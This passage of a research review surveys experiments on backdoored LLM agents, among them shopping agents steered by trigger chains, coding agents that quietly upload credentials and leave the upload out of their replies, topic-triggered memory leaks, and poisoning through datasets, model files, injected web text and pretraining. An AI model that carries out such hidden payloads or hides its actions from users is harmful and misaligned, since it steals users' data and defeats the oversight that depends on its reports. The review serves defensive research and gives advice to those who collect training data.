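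In later work on the sneaker attack, the purchase no longer has to fit the request. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, trained Qwen3-4B agents to buy one expensive pair of sneakers whatever size, colour or budget the user specified. Each training run used only two poisoned trajectories alongside 200 clean ones. Most randomly chosen pairs of poisoned trajectories had no effect, but the best of 750 pairs succeeded in 84% of tests. Yang and colleagues' success rates may therefore also depend on which 50 trajectories they used.

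### A chain of cues along the way

The brand attacks each depend on one trigger. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that needs several cues in a fixed order. The first is in the user's request, and the others are in the pages the shop returns. Each action the attacker chose takes the agent to a page with the next cue, leading it towards the attacker's product.

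The imagined attacker is a company that offers a ready-made shopping agent and controls all of its training. It explores the shop in advance, finds a route to the product it wants to sell, and picks out text on the pages along that route to serve as cues. The resulting policy has three modes:

$$\pi = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{mal},k} & \text{if cue } k \text{ is present and cues } 1,\ldots,k-1 \text{ have appeared in order} \\ \pi_{\text{rollback}} & \text{if some cue has appeared but the chain is broken} \\ \pi_{\text{benign}} & \text{if no cue has appeared} \end{cases}$$

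In the first mode, the agent takes the $k$-th action on the attacker's route. In the second, it steps back when a cue is missing or out of order, which prevents accidental purchases that might reveal the backdoor. In the third, it shops normally. To teach the second mode, Qiu and colleagues added examples of broken chains to the training data, alongside clean trajectories and examples of the full chain.

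They tested a three-step chain on four text models. The attack's success rate, averaged over the three steps, ranged from 97% to 100% across the models, and the false-trigger rate was close to zero. However, an attacker needs all three steps to work in the same run. The attack was least successful on Llama3.1-8B, where it worked 99%, 98% and 95% of the time at the successive steps. If failures at each step are independent, it would complete the whole route in about 92% of runs.

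Three of the models stepped back almost every time the chain was broken. Llama3.1-8B did so in 88% of cases on average, but in only 57% when the agent had seen the first and third cues without the second. It still didn't take the attacker's action in those cases. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text. They report 100% attack success at the third step in their summary but 75% in their detailed breakdown, so it's unclear how well the full chain works on this model.

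### The gain in robustness

Qiu and colleagues also report that the backdoor can make an agent better at its ordinary work. For each model, they compared the original, a version fine-tuned on clean trajectories, and a version with the backdoor. The figures below are the shares of ordinary shopping tasks each version completed with no cues present and no faults in the shop.

| Model | Original | Clean fine-tuning | Backdoored |
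|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38% | 56% | 68% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 18% | 10% |

AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B had been trained on WebShop before the experiment. AgentLM-7B improved substantially, while AgentEvol-7B only returned to its original level. For the two general-purpose models, clean fine-tuning worked better than the backdoor.

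The researchers then made the shop unreliable. When the first page came back empty, the original AgentEvol-7B completed none of its tasks, the clean version completed 55%, and the backdoored version completed 78%. This is the best evidence for the claimed robustness. The backdoored agent seems to have handled the empty page better because it had been trained to go back from pages that didn't contain what it expected.

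The evidence is weaker for a shop that sometimes returns a random page. Backdoored AgentLM-7B completed 47% of tasks in this shop, compared with 39% for the clean version, but nearly all of that advantage came from runs in which no random page appeared. When a random page did appear, the backdoored version completed only 1.8% of tasks and the clean version completed none.

Qiu and colleagues credit the gains to the added training data, which seems right. An honest developer could presumably get the same benefit by training an agent to back out of unexpected pages, without any payload. The experiment included no clean agent trained this way, so it can't show that the backdoor itself contributed anything. But a buyer comparing the three versions of AgentLM-7B on ordinary tasks would have chosen the one with the backdoor.

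### Where the outcome goes wrong

In the main Chain-of-Trigger experiment, the agent buys the most expensive item in the shop. Its first search already departs from the user's request, but the user has lost nothing at that point, and the agent could still go back and find a suitable product. The outcome becomes wrong when the agent selects and buys the attacker's item, which anyone who read the order confirmation would notice.

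Qiu and colleagues also tried two less conspicuous targets, an item within a certain price range and products from a particular brand. Both backdoors worked on AgentLM-7B, and both could sometimes lead to a purchase that fits the request. For example, a user who wants $60 shoes might be happy with a pair that the attacker chose from the $40 to $80 range. But they didn't report how often the triggered agents met the user's requirements, so the results show only that an attacker can control the path of a search, not that the search can still end in a purchase the user would accept.

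## Adding a hidden tool call beside the legitimate one

The agent does the requested work as usual and makes one extra tool call for the attacker. This avoids the conflict faced by a steered shopping agent, which has to serve both the user and the attacker with a single purchase. For example, if a developer asks a backdoored agent to undo the last change to some code, the agent runs the right command and another that copies the developer's passwords to an outside server. It then truthfully replies that it has undone the change.

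The attack turns the agent's action $a_i$ into a pair, $(a_i, b)$, where $b$ is the attacker's call, and the environment returns a pair of results, $(o_i, o_b)$. Zhang and Pei point out that modern interfaces already let a model request several calls in one step. As long as $b$ doesn't disturb anything the task depends on, $o_i$ is the same as it would have been without the attack. But $o_b$ also enters the model's context, and a model that describes its work to the user might well mention the extra call, so the attacker needs the agent to leave it out.

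### The SilentCall experiments

Pallakonda and colleagues call their version of this attack SilentCall. They imagine an attacker who trains an agent for software work and publishes its weights. A user picks the agent for its benchmark scores and lets it run commands on their own machine. At first the user may read each command before approving it, but after a run of good results they switch to automatic approval and read only the agent's summaries.

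To make the training data, the researchers had language models write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does routine software work by running shell commands. They then made two copies of each conversation. In the clean copy, the system message gives a date in an earlier year. In the poisoned copy, the date falls in a year the attacker has chosen, and the assistant's first set of tool calls includes an extra command that uploads the user's credentials. A made-up result then shows that the upload worked. The copies are otherwise identical, including everything the assistant writes to the user.

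The researchers used about a third of the conversations for training and the rest for testing. They kept both copies of each conversation in the same set, so the agents had never seen the test requests. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights), and trained a clean baseline of each size on the clean copies alone. They then put each backdoored model through two versions of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that score well. This gave them six backdoored agents in total.

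Each agent was tested on 1,000 conversations with the trigger date and 1,000 with earlier dates, drawn from the same pool of requests. In these tests the models always chose the most probable next token.

| Agent | Correct call, no trigger | Attack success | False triggers | Replies mentioning the extra call | Extra calls made with the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
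| 4B, clean baseline | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 4B, backdoored by fine-tuning | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 96.2% |
| 4B, plus reinforcement learning | 88.2–88.7% | 99.7% | 0–0.2% | 0% | 96.2% |
| 8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 8B, clean baseline | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 8B, backdoored by fine-tuning | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0% | 97.0% |
| 8B, plus reinforcement learning | 89.0–89.7% | 99.8–99.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 95.2–96.4% |

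The clean baselines never made the extra call, and they chose the right command about as often as the backdoored agents. Each baseline was trained on the same conversations without their poisoned copies, so those copies must have caused the backdoored agents to leak. Reinforcement learning barely changed any of these figures.

For the 4B agent trained by fine-tuning alone, the extra call appeared in 996 of the 1,000 triggered conversations. In 958 of them, it accompanied the command the user needed. The other 38 are the riskiest for the attacker because the malicious call appears alone, and the user may notice that the agent hasn't done what they asked.

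The 96% figure is higher than it should be. The same agent chose the right command only 88% of the time on untriggered requests, and stealing credentials as well is unlikely to make it more accurate. The two figures probably use different definitions of a match. Either way, both describe a single command, while each conversation contains two or three user requests.

Even at a false-trigger rate of 0.3%, an agent that handled 50 requests a day would leak credentials about once a week, possibly for years before the attacker's chosen date. Each leak benefits the attacker but also gives somebody a chance to notice.

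Pallakonda and colleagues used the same year as the trigger in training and testing. They say the agent leaks once the date reaches that year, but it's unclear whether it would continue after the year ended. They also tried only one payload and one family of models, and caution that others may behave differently.

### Why the agent leaves the call out of its reply

In the spring of 2026, the same team had thought that a model would need separate training to hide the attack. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Sleeper Cell* that models backdoored by fine-tuning alone often produce replies that reveal what they have done, such as telling the user that they exported the credentials. The team therefore added reinforcement learning with a reward that fell to zero if the agent's reply or hidden reasoning contained words that revealed the attack.

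The SilentCall results suggest that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, at least for keeping the upload out of the agent's reply. The two agents trained by fine-tuning alone never mentioned the upload in the main test.

The paired conversations explain why. Let $r$ be one of the assistant's replies, and let $h$ be everything that comes before it in the clean copy. In the poisoned copy, the history $\hat{h}$ has a different date and also contains the attacker's call $b$ and its result $o_b$. Fine-tuning on both copies raises two probabilities:

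$$\pi_\theta(r \mid h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_\theta(r \mid \hat{h}), \quad \text{where } \hat{h} \text{ includes } b \text{ and } o_b$$

The reply $r$ is the same text in both. It comes from a conversation with no upload, so it doesn't mention one. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so as $r$ and similar replies become more likely after an upload, replies that mention the upload become less likely. The last factor in the Thought-Attack objective has the same effect.

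When Pallakonda and colleagues gave the original Qwen3 model a context that already contained the malicious call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. Training on the poisoned conversations therefore taught the backdoored agents not to mention it.

It is harder to explain why the spring experiments seemed to need a reward for silence, because their training conversations also had replies that described only the requested work. This may be partly because the earlier reward also covered the model's hidden reasoning, whereas the SilentCall measure covers only the reply. An agent could think about the upload in its reasoning and still not mention it to the user.

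The figure of 0% may also be slightly too low. The researchers searched the replies for text that identifies the upload and checked the matches by hand. This search would miss a vaguer admission, such as "I also backed up your settings." But if they used the same search on the original model, its rate of over 90% suggests that when a model mentions the upload, the search usually finds it. The rate of admissions stayed below 0.4% when they made the models' choices more random, even at the most extreme setting.

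An honest developer could presumably teach an agent a milder form of the same habit by accident, since an agent trained on replies that don't mention routine steps will learn to leave them out too. A summary is therefore weak evidence for or against an attack, whether it omits a tool call or seems complete.

### Back-Reveal: a topic as the trigger

Zhang and Pei call their attack Back-Reveal. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model as a specialist assistant for a particular group, such as livestreamers, people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, or students of AI. The backdoor activates when a request contains certain ordinary words from that field. A trigger consists of one to five words, which can appear anywhere in the request.

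The attack requires an agent that can read a memory of the user's earlier conversations and send requests to websites. Once the backdoor is triggered, the agent reads the memory, which may hold the user's name, location and contact details. It then searches the web for an answer to the user's question and, in the same step, sends the stored details to the attacker's server in a request that looks like another search.

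Each of these calls is plausible by itself, since assistants often check what a user has told them before and often look things up. The harm comes when the agent puts what it found in the first call into a request to an outsider, so the attack is less conspicuous than a command that uploads passwords while the agent is editing code.

The attacker's server also returns a response to the extra call, and the agent may use it in its answer. In SilentCall, the response only confirms that the upload worked, and the agent ignores it. In Back-Reveal, the attacker can partly write the answer by returning text that helps with the user's question but also leads the agent to ask the user for more personal details.

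Zhang and Pei trained three models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, and tested each combination of model, field and trigger length on 1,000 triggered requests. They counted an attack as successful if the agent read the memory and then sent a request to the attacker's server. They ran the calls in an isolated environment with invented user data.

| Words in the trigger | Attack success | False triggers |
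|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers did better on both measures, but they aren't necessarily better for the attacker. The success rate covers only requests that contain every word of the trigger, and far fewer people will happen to use five particular words than one. A one-word trigger that works 94% of the time could easily collect more data than a five-word trigger that works 98% of the time. Zhang and Pei chose triggers of two or three words for their later experiments.

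The false-trigger rates come from 5,000 general-purpose requests, most of which probably had little to do with the three fields. A livestreamer's question without any of the trigger words would be a harder test. The Query-Attack sneaker agents misfired only on requests close to their trigger, so Back-Reveal might also misfire more often on requests within its own field.

### Kerkoporta: payloads that end the task and payloads that don't

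SilentCall and Back-Reveal involve fairly short exchanges. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that work through many steps on their own. The attack is named after a gate in the walls of Constantinople that, according to the historian Doukas, was open when Ottoman troops entered the city in 1453.

Syros and colleagues divide payloads by what happens to the user's task. A truncating payload ends the task, for example by deleting the folder the agent is working in. An interleaving payload runs while the agent continues the task. Only an interleaving payload is the kind of added call SilentCall uses, because a user whose files have disappeared will know that something went wrong.

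To make training examples for a truncating payload, the researchers cut off the recorded trajectory after the malicious call and added a short ending. For an interleaving payload, they kept the rest of the trajectory and trained on that too, so the model learned to finish the task after making the call.

The three payloads tested were a truncating one, which deletes the working folder, and two interleaving ones. One of the interleaving payloads changes the user's settings so that every later command is also sent to the attacker, and the other lets the attacker connect to the machine. Both keep doing harm after the agent finishes, so the attacker needs only one successful call.

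The trigger is a rare string that the agent comes across in the name or contents of a file. The user's request is ordinary, such as asking for a project summary. A rare string gives the attacker more control over when the backdoor activates than a date or a topic would, but somebody has to get it into a file that the agent will read.

Syros and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean trajectories. They added poisoned ones equal to either 25% or 50% of that number, and matched each poisoned trajectory with a clean version of itself. If $\rho$ is the poison rate, the poisoned share of the whole training set is therefore

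$$\frac{\rho}{1+2\rho}$$

which comes to one sixth at the lower rate and one quarter at the higher.

The agents were tested on held-out tasks similar to those in training and on five public code repositories unlike anything in the training data. An attack counted as successful only if the payload ran and had its intended effect.

| Model and payload | Similar tasks, 25% rate | Similar tasks, 50% rate | New repositories, 25% rate | New repositories, 50% rate |
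|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, delete folder | 95.3% | 95.3% | 63.4% | 84.4% |
| 4B, report later commands | 92.2% | 85.9% | 32.7% | 94.8% |
| 4B, open a connection | 85.9% | 93.7% | 44.3% | 89.7% |
| 9B, delete folder | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| 9B, report later commands | 95.3% | 93.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, open a connection | 96.9% | 95.3% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On similar tasks, the backdoor worked about as well at the lower poison rate as at the higher one. But in new repositories, it worked only 33% to 63% of the time at the lower rate, versus 84% to 95% at the higher rate. Testing only on similar tasks would have missed this difference. The larger model wasn't consistently easier or harder to backdoor.

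The backdoors rarely activated without the trigger. The average false-trigger rate was zero in every case but one, where the 9B agent opened a connection in 5% of clean runs. All of these false triggers came from a single repository, where the agent opened a connection in a quarter of the clean runs.

Results vary widely between new repositories, which the averages don't show. At the lower rate, the 4B agent never carried out any of the three payloads in one repository but carried them out at least 90% of the time in another. Each figure also comes from only 20 runs per repository, and Syros and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring the backdoor itself, but an attacker would care about all the runs. For the 4B agent that reports later commands, the published rate of 94.8% corresponds to 85 successes in 100 runs.

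These results also call for caution about SilentCall, because its test conversations came from the same generator as its training conversations. Its 99.6% success rate is therefore most comparable to the figures for similar tasks. SilentCall might hold up better in new settings, since a date that always appears in the system message may be easier for a model to recognise than a string somewhere in a file, but Pallakonda and colleagues don't report testing this.

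### Moving between coding tools

An attacker who publishes a model doesn't know what software people will run it in. Syros and colleagues produced their training trajectories in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, then tested the agents without further training in the open-source tool Pi and in OpenAI's Codex. For these tests, they used an interleaving payload and the higher poison rate.

The 4B agent succeeded 97% of the time in Claude Code, 74% in Pi and 37% in Codex. The 9B agent succeeded 91%, 77% and 63% of the time. Syros and colleagues think the success rate probably drops in Codex because its format for shell commands differs from the one in the training data. Pi's format is closer to Claude Code's. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because in Pi the 4B agent succeeded in 85% to 95% of runs in four of the five repositories and in no runs in the other.

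The researchers also made a backdoor that works in only one coding tool. It needs both the trigger string and a particular function that Claude Code offers to the model. With both present, the attack succeeded 63% of the time for the 4B agent and 95% for the 9B agent. It never succeeded when they kept the string but removed the function or ran the agents in Pi. An attacker could use such a backdoor to target one company's customers. A safety test in one coding tool may therefore reveal little about how the same model behaves in another.

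### Whether the user's task still gets done

The attacks differ most in who triggers them. A date trigger affects every user of the model at once, a topic trigger affects a particular group of people, and a string in a file affects whoever works on that file. The attacks also differ in how much the researchers checked while the backdoor was active.

| | SilentCall | Back-Reveal | Kerkoporta, interleaving payloads |
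|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Date in the system message | Ordinary words in the request | Rare string in a file |
| What the user sees | A reply about the requested work | An answer to the question, perhaps with follow-up questions | A reply about the requested work |
| Measured how often the reply mentions the attack | Yes | No | No |
| Measured the user's task with the trigger present | Only whether the correct call was made | No | No |

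Zhang and Pei trained their agents to give a helpful answer after the leak, and they argue that the visible reply contains almost no sign of the leak. Syros and colleagues give an example in which the agent's final reply mentions only the task. Neither team counted how often this happened. The Kerkoporta agents didn't tell the user about the hidden call, but they did acknowledge the trigger in their written reasoning.

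None of these experiments measured how often the agent finished the user's task while the backdoor was active. Zhang and Pei ran standard benchmarks without the trigger, as did Syros and colleagues. Pallakonda and colleagues came closest by checking that the malicious call accompanied the correct one, but the agent might still go wrong later because the extra call and its result remain in its context. The older translation experiment by Yang and colleagues is stronger in this respect because its pass rate covers triggered requests.

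Agents with an added call probably still finish their work most of the time, because they can do the same tasks when the trigger is absent and the extra call needn't interfere with anything. But "most of the time" could mean 95% or 70%, and at 70% users would have far more reason to look closely at what the agent was doing.

Measuring this would have taken little extra work. One Kerkoporta test task asks the agent to open two files and report a software package's version and purpose. The attack runs already included the trigger, so the researchers would only have had to check whether the agent gave the right version number.

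## How poisoned training data installs the behaviour

Fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples teaches an agent to take the attacker's action when the trigger is present and to behave normally when it isn't. In experiments, this has taken from two to about a thousand poisoned examples.

### What the model learns from the mixture

SilentCall's paired conversations make the process easy to follow. Let $h$ be everything in a clean conversation up to the point where the agent makes the correct call $a$. In the poisoned copy, the history $h^{+}$ is the same except for the date, and the agent makes both $a$ and the attacker's call $b$. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

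$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{\text{clean}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\;-\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\log\pi_\theta(a,b\mid h^{+})$$

Suppose there are $B$ clean examples and $N$ poisoned ones, and only the date distinguishes their histories. A model that ignored the date couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so the best it could do would be to add the attacker's call with probability $N/(N+B)$. With equal numbers of each, it would be wrong about half the time. A model that uses the date can fit both kinds almost perfectly and get a much lower loss, so training pushes the model towards using it.

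The clean examples are part of the attack because, without them, the model could reach a low loss by making the extra call in every conversation, and somebody would soon notice. Boisvert and colleagues used the same idea for web browsing. They copied randomly chosen steps from a clean dataset, added the trigger to each copy and replaced its action with one that leaks data. They also kept the original steps.

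### How many examples it takes

Pallakonda and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, varying the data from 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and from 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent leaked credentials in at least 90% of triggered tests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when nearly half of the training data was poisoned. Installation became common once there were about 1,000 poisoned examples. It did not rise or fall steadily with the poisoned share of the data, so that share was a poor predictor.

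An agent that misses the 90% mark can still be unsafe. At one combination near the boundary, the researchers trained four agents that differed only in their random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Even the least affected agent leaked passwords in almost a quarter of triggered conversations. The four runs finished with almost identical losses, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

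The number of clean examples affected how often backdoored agents made the extra call without the trigger. Of the 36 backdoored agents trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 made the call in at most 2% of untriggered tests, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

There is a plausible reason for the boundary to fall near equal numbers. If a model weighs evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, its odds of making the extra call are

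$$\log\frac{P(\text{extra call})}{P(\text{no extra call})}=\log\frac{N}{B}+e$$

Here $e$ measures how strongly the conversation resembles the poisoned examples (positive) or the clean ones (negative). If the agent has learned the trigger thoroughly, $e$ is far from zero and $N/B$ hardly matters. If it has learned the trigger only loosely, $e$ is close to zero and the agent defaults to the more common behaviour. With 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 clean ones, the default odds are four to one in favour of the extra call.

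Boisvert and colleagues found much lower thresholds when they poisoned data for τ-Bench and WebArena. Their payload was also a data leak.

| Experiment | What was counted | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilentCall | Conversations | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 in many runs |
| τ-Bench | Trajectories | 40 (0% success), 80 (1%) | 100 (97%) |
| WebArena | Single steps | Fewer than 225 | 454 (99%) |

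The jump on τ-Bench between 80 and 100 examples is surprising, but it might well occur elsewhere in another set of training runs, given how much the random seed mattered in SilentCall. Treating 80 as a safe number would therefore be unwise.

### Why the thresholds differ

The numbers in the table are in different units. A SilentCall conversation contains two or three requests, while a WebArena example is one observation and one action. For WebArena, the table gives the smallest number that had any effect, 225, while for SilentCall it gives the number needed for 90% success. SilentCall also trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Boisvert and colleagues trained the whole model on τ-Bench and WebArena. Training the whole model may make new behaviour easier to learn.

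The wording of the trigger also affects how much poisoned data an attack needs. On WebArena, Boisvert and colleagues compared a trigger written in ordinary language with one of about the same length that looked like random characters. With 5% of the data poisoned, the ordinary-language trigger worked 98.2% of the time and the random one 8.4%. Raising the share to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59% but cut the agent's success rate on normal tasks from 21.6% to 11.4%. A model has presumably already learned to represent ordinary phrases during earlier training, so it needs fewer examples to connect one with an action.

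Larger models may also need fewer examples. With 200 poisoned trajectories on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. But size alone can't explain the gap between SilentCall and τ-Bench. In the Kerkoporta experiments, about 600 poisoned trajectories were enough for success rates of about 86% or more in a 4-billion-parameter model, at least on tasks similar to the training data. SilentCall needed more examples than that with a model of about the same size.

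Poisoning may work best when the payload is close to something the agent already does. A shopping agent knows how to search for a brand, and as few as five poisoned trajectories had a clear effect in Yang and colleagues' experiment. SilentCall's agents, by contrast, had to learn to produce a specific upload command they would otherwise never have written.

The choice of examples can matter as well. Two poisoned trajectories were enough to install the behaviour in the sneaker-buying agent that Muhamed and colleagues trained, if they were the right two. An attacker who can test many sets and pick the best may therefore need fewer examples than a threshold measured with typical examples suggests.

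### What this means for someone who buys or collects data

If the backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned trajectories rather than their share, a supplier's promise that 99% of its trajectories are clean means little without the size of the dataset. A collection of 4,000 could contain up to 40 poisoned trajectories, which had no effect on τ-Bench. A collection of 100,000 could contain up to 1,000, enough to install SilentCall in many runs.

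Adding more clean data probably won't dilute the poison either. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the agent to act differently when it appears. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only about fourfold, too little to show what happens in a collection a hundred times larger. But they point out that Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, when about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simpler backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

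When the number of poisoned trajectories is fixed, spot checks also become less effective as the dataset grows. If 100 of 4,000 trajectories are poisoned and a reviewer reads 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one poisoned trajectory is about 92%. If the same 100 are hidden among 400,000, the chance is about 2.5%. The reviewer still has to recognise the poison. An unexplained upload of passwords should stand out, but a translation that uses the attacker's favoured service won't.

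Limiting how much data any one supplier contributes would be a sensible precaution, since an attacker would then need several suppliers or false identities to contribute enough poisoned examples. This would help most when the attack requires hundreds of examples, and would do almost nothing against an attacker who needs only two well-chosen trajectories.

### Three routes into the supply chain

Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways for an attacker to reach a developer's agent. The most direct is to supply poisoned trajectories, as in the threshold experiments. ServiceNow's plain-language account of the research, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, gives the example of an attacker who contributes to an open dataset that developers already trust. The attacker needs to know what the agent can see and which actions its software accepts, but doesn't need access to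 the model or the training run.

The second route is to publish a base model that already contains the backdoor. A developer who downloads it may fine-tune it on clean data and assume that the agent is safe. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that the attacker could also be someone other than the original publisher. Other people quickly repackage popular models into compressed versions for home computers, and any of them could add a backdoor.

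A base model can be compromised without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons (small computing units inside the model) can give a capable agent a hidden payload. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, notes that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Inspecting every training example would therefore not rule out a backdoor. Microsoft also reports that advanced AI agents can find these edits by looking for anomalies in the weights.

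Two days after that post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. These are the first two routes that Boisvert and colleagues tested, now with coding agents as the target.

The third route is to plant instructions in a website or tool that a teacher model uses while the developer records its trajectories. This route is the least obvious because the attacker never directly modifies the dataset or the model. If the teacher follows the instructions, the developer's software records the malicious action as part of a normal trajectory.

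For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues put the instructions in the output of a tool that appeared to keep compliance records, which poisoned 200 of 4,000 trajectories. For WebArena, they hid the instructions in web pages, which poisoned 1,242 of about 54,000 steps. Both totals are well above the thresholds they had found for direct poisoning, which helps explain why the trained student models obeyed the injected text so reliably.

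An attacker using this route has less control than one who supplies the data. The teacher has to visit the right pages and obey the injected instructions often enough, and the attacker can't count how often this happens. The tests also used the injected instructions themselves as the trigger, so they show that training can make an agent much more likely to obey such text, but not that a harmless phrase from the same page would make it leak data.

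### Why keeping only successful trajectories doesn't help

Developers often discard trajectories in which the agent failed, so that the student doesn't learn from mistakes. To see what this does to the poison, let $\rho$ be the poisoned share before filtering, and let $s_p$ and $s_c$ be the success rates of the poisoned and clean trajectories. The poisoned share afterwards is

$$\rho'=\frac{\rho\,s_p}{\rho\,s_p+(1-\rho)\,s_c}$$

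If the payload doesn't affect the task, poisoned and clean trajectories succeed equally often, and filtering leaves the poisoned share unchanged. The share rises if poisoned trajectories succeed more often. For example, if 2.5% of the trajectories are poisoned and the attacker has made sure that all of them succeed, while 80% of the clean ones do, the poisoned share after filtering is about 3.1%. The filter helps only when the payload tends to make the task fail. A backdoor that deletes the user's files might leave few successful trajectories to learn from, but one that quietly copies those files could leave plenty.

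For the direct attack on τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each of 500 tasks and kept the roughly 4,000 successful trajectories. They then made poisoned versions by inserting the trigger and the leak. Because they apparently added the poison after filtering, the experiment doesn't quite test the filter. But a leak to an outside server doesn't change the customer's order, so a check on the order probably wouldn't have caught it.

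The web experiment is a better test. One language model inferred the goal of the teacher's steps from a summary of them. Another scored how much sense the trajectory made for that goal, and the researchers kept only high-scoring trajectories. The 1,242 poisoned steps had passed both stages, so an extra call in the middle of a sensible trajectory evidently didn't lower its score enough to get it removed.

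Boisvert and colleagues expect reinforcement learning that scores only the final result to have the same weakness. An agent that completes the task but also leaks data would still get the full reward, so training may even strengthen the leaking behaviour. They didn't test this, because all their agents learned by imitation.

### Poison in the pretraining data

All the experiments above start with a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who can publish web pages might be able to plant a backdoor during pretraining, long before anyone turns the model into an agent.

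Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this by training models from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. The researchers then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, and the main trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. An employee of that company could easily mention such a path in a request, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert the trigger.

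After all the training, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, 51.9% with the mid-sized one and 13.1% with the smallest. Models trained without the poisoned data never produced the command.

Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is the share of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally likely to produce the command, a chance of only 8% per attempt would be enough to reach that figure. They defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attack on a whole company, but the figure isn't comparable with SilentCall's 99.6%, which is the rate for a single attempt. Hu and colleagues' measure also doesn't require the agent to complete the user's task, so the user may see that something went wrong.

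With a rare string as the trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data takes about 500,000 documents. With the same rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, the command still appeared for 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from one training run, but the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

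The result depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and runs the command, much like the trajectories used in fine-tuning. Others were ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. With the company's name as the trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7% figure, compared with only 3.2% for the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but does not correct a false belief about the world.

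This may also explain when the backdoor appeared. The attack seldom worked straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned how to act as an agent. After the developer's own clean fine-tuning data taught it the skills it needed, the attack worked on 92% of prompts. Two further rounds of clean training, one on human preferences and one using reinforcement learning, left the rate almost unchanged.

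### Later clean training

Backdoors from fine-tuning can be just as persistent. When Boisvert and colleagues trained heavily poisoned agents further on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and 100% of the time on WebArena, even though the WebArena examples came from the same source as the original training data. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different method. They assumed that a defender doesn't know the original trigger, so they installed a second backdoor with their own trigger, hoping it would displace the first. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, this erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In about 19% of cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action, in 10% the original backdoor survived in a weakened form, and in 15% it survived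 intact. The researchers then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger, after which the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This method probably worked better because it directly changes how the agent responds to triggers, whereas training on clean examples that don't contain the trigger gives the agent no reason to change its response to it.

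## Why checks on the result miss the corruption

After training an agent, a developer usually tests it with an outcome check, which evaluates only the final answer or the final state of the agent's environment. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, counts a task as solved if the agent's code changes pass a set of tests. An outcome check can miss a backdoor because the test tasks don't contain the trigger, so the agent never carries out the payload. It can also miss one when the agent does carry out the payload but the result is just as good as it would have been otherwise.

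| | The payload changes the result | The payload leaves the result unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **The test contains the trigger** | Sneaker-buying agent asked for sneakers: worse purchases | Translation agent asked for translations: translations as good as a clean agent's |
| **The test lacks the trigger** | Sneaker-buying agent asked for other goods: normal purchases | SilentCall agent given an earlier date: normal work, no extra call |

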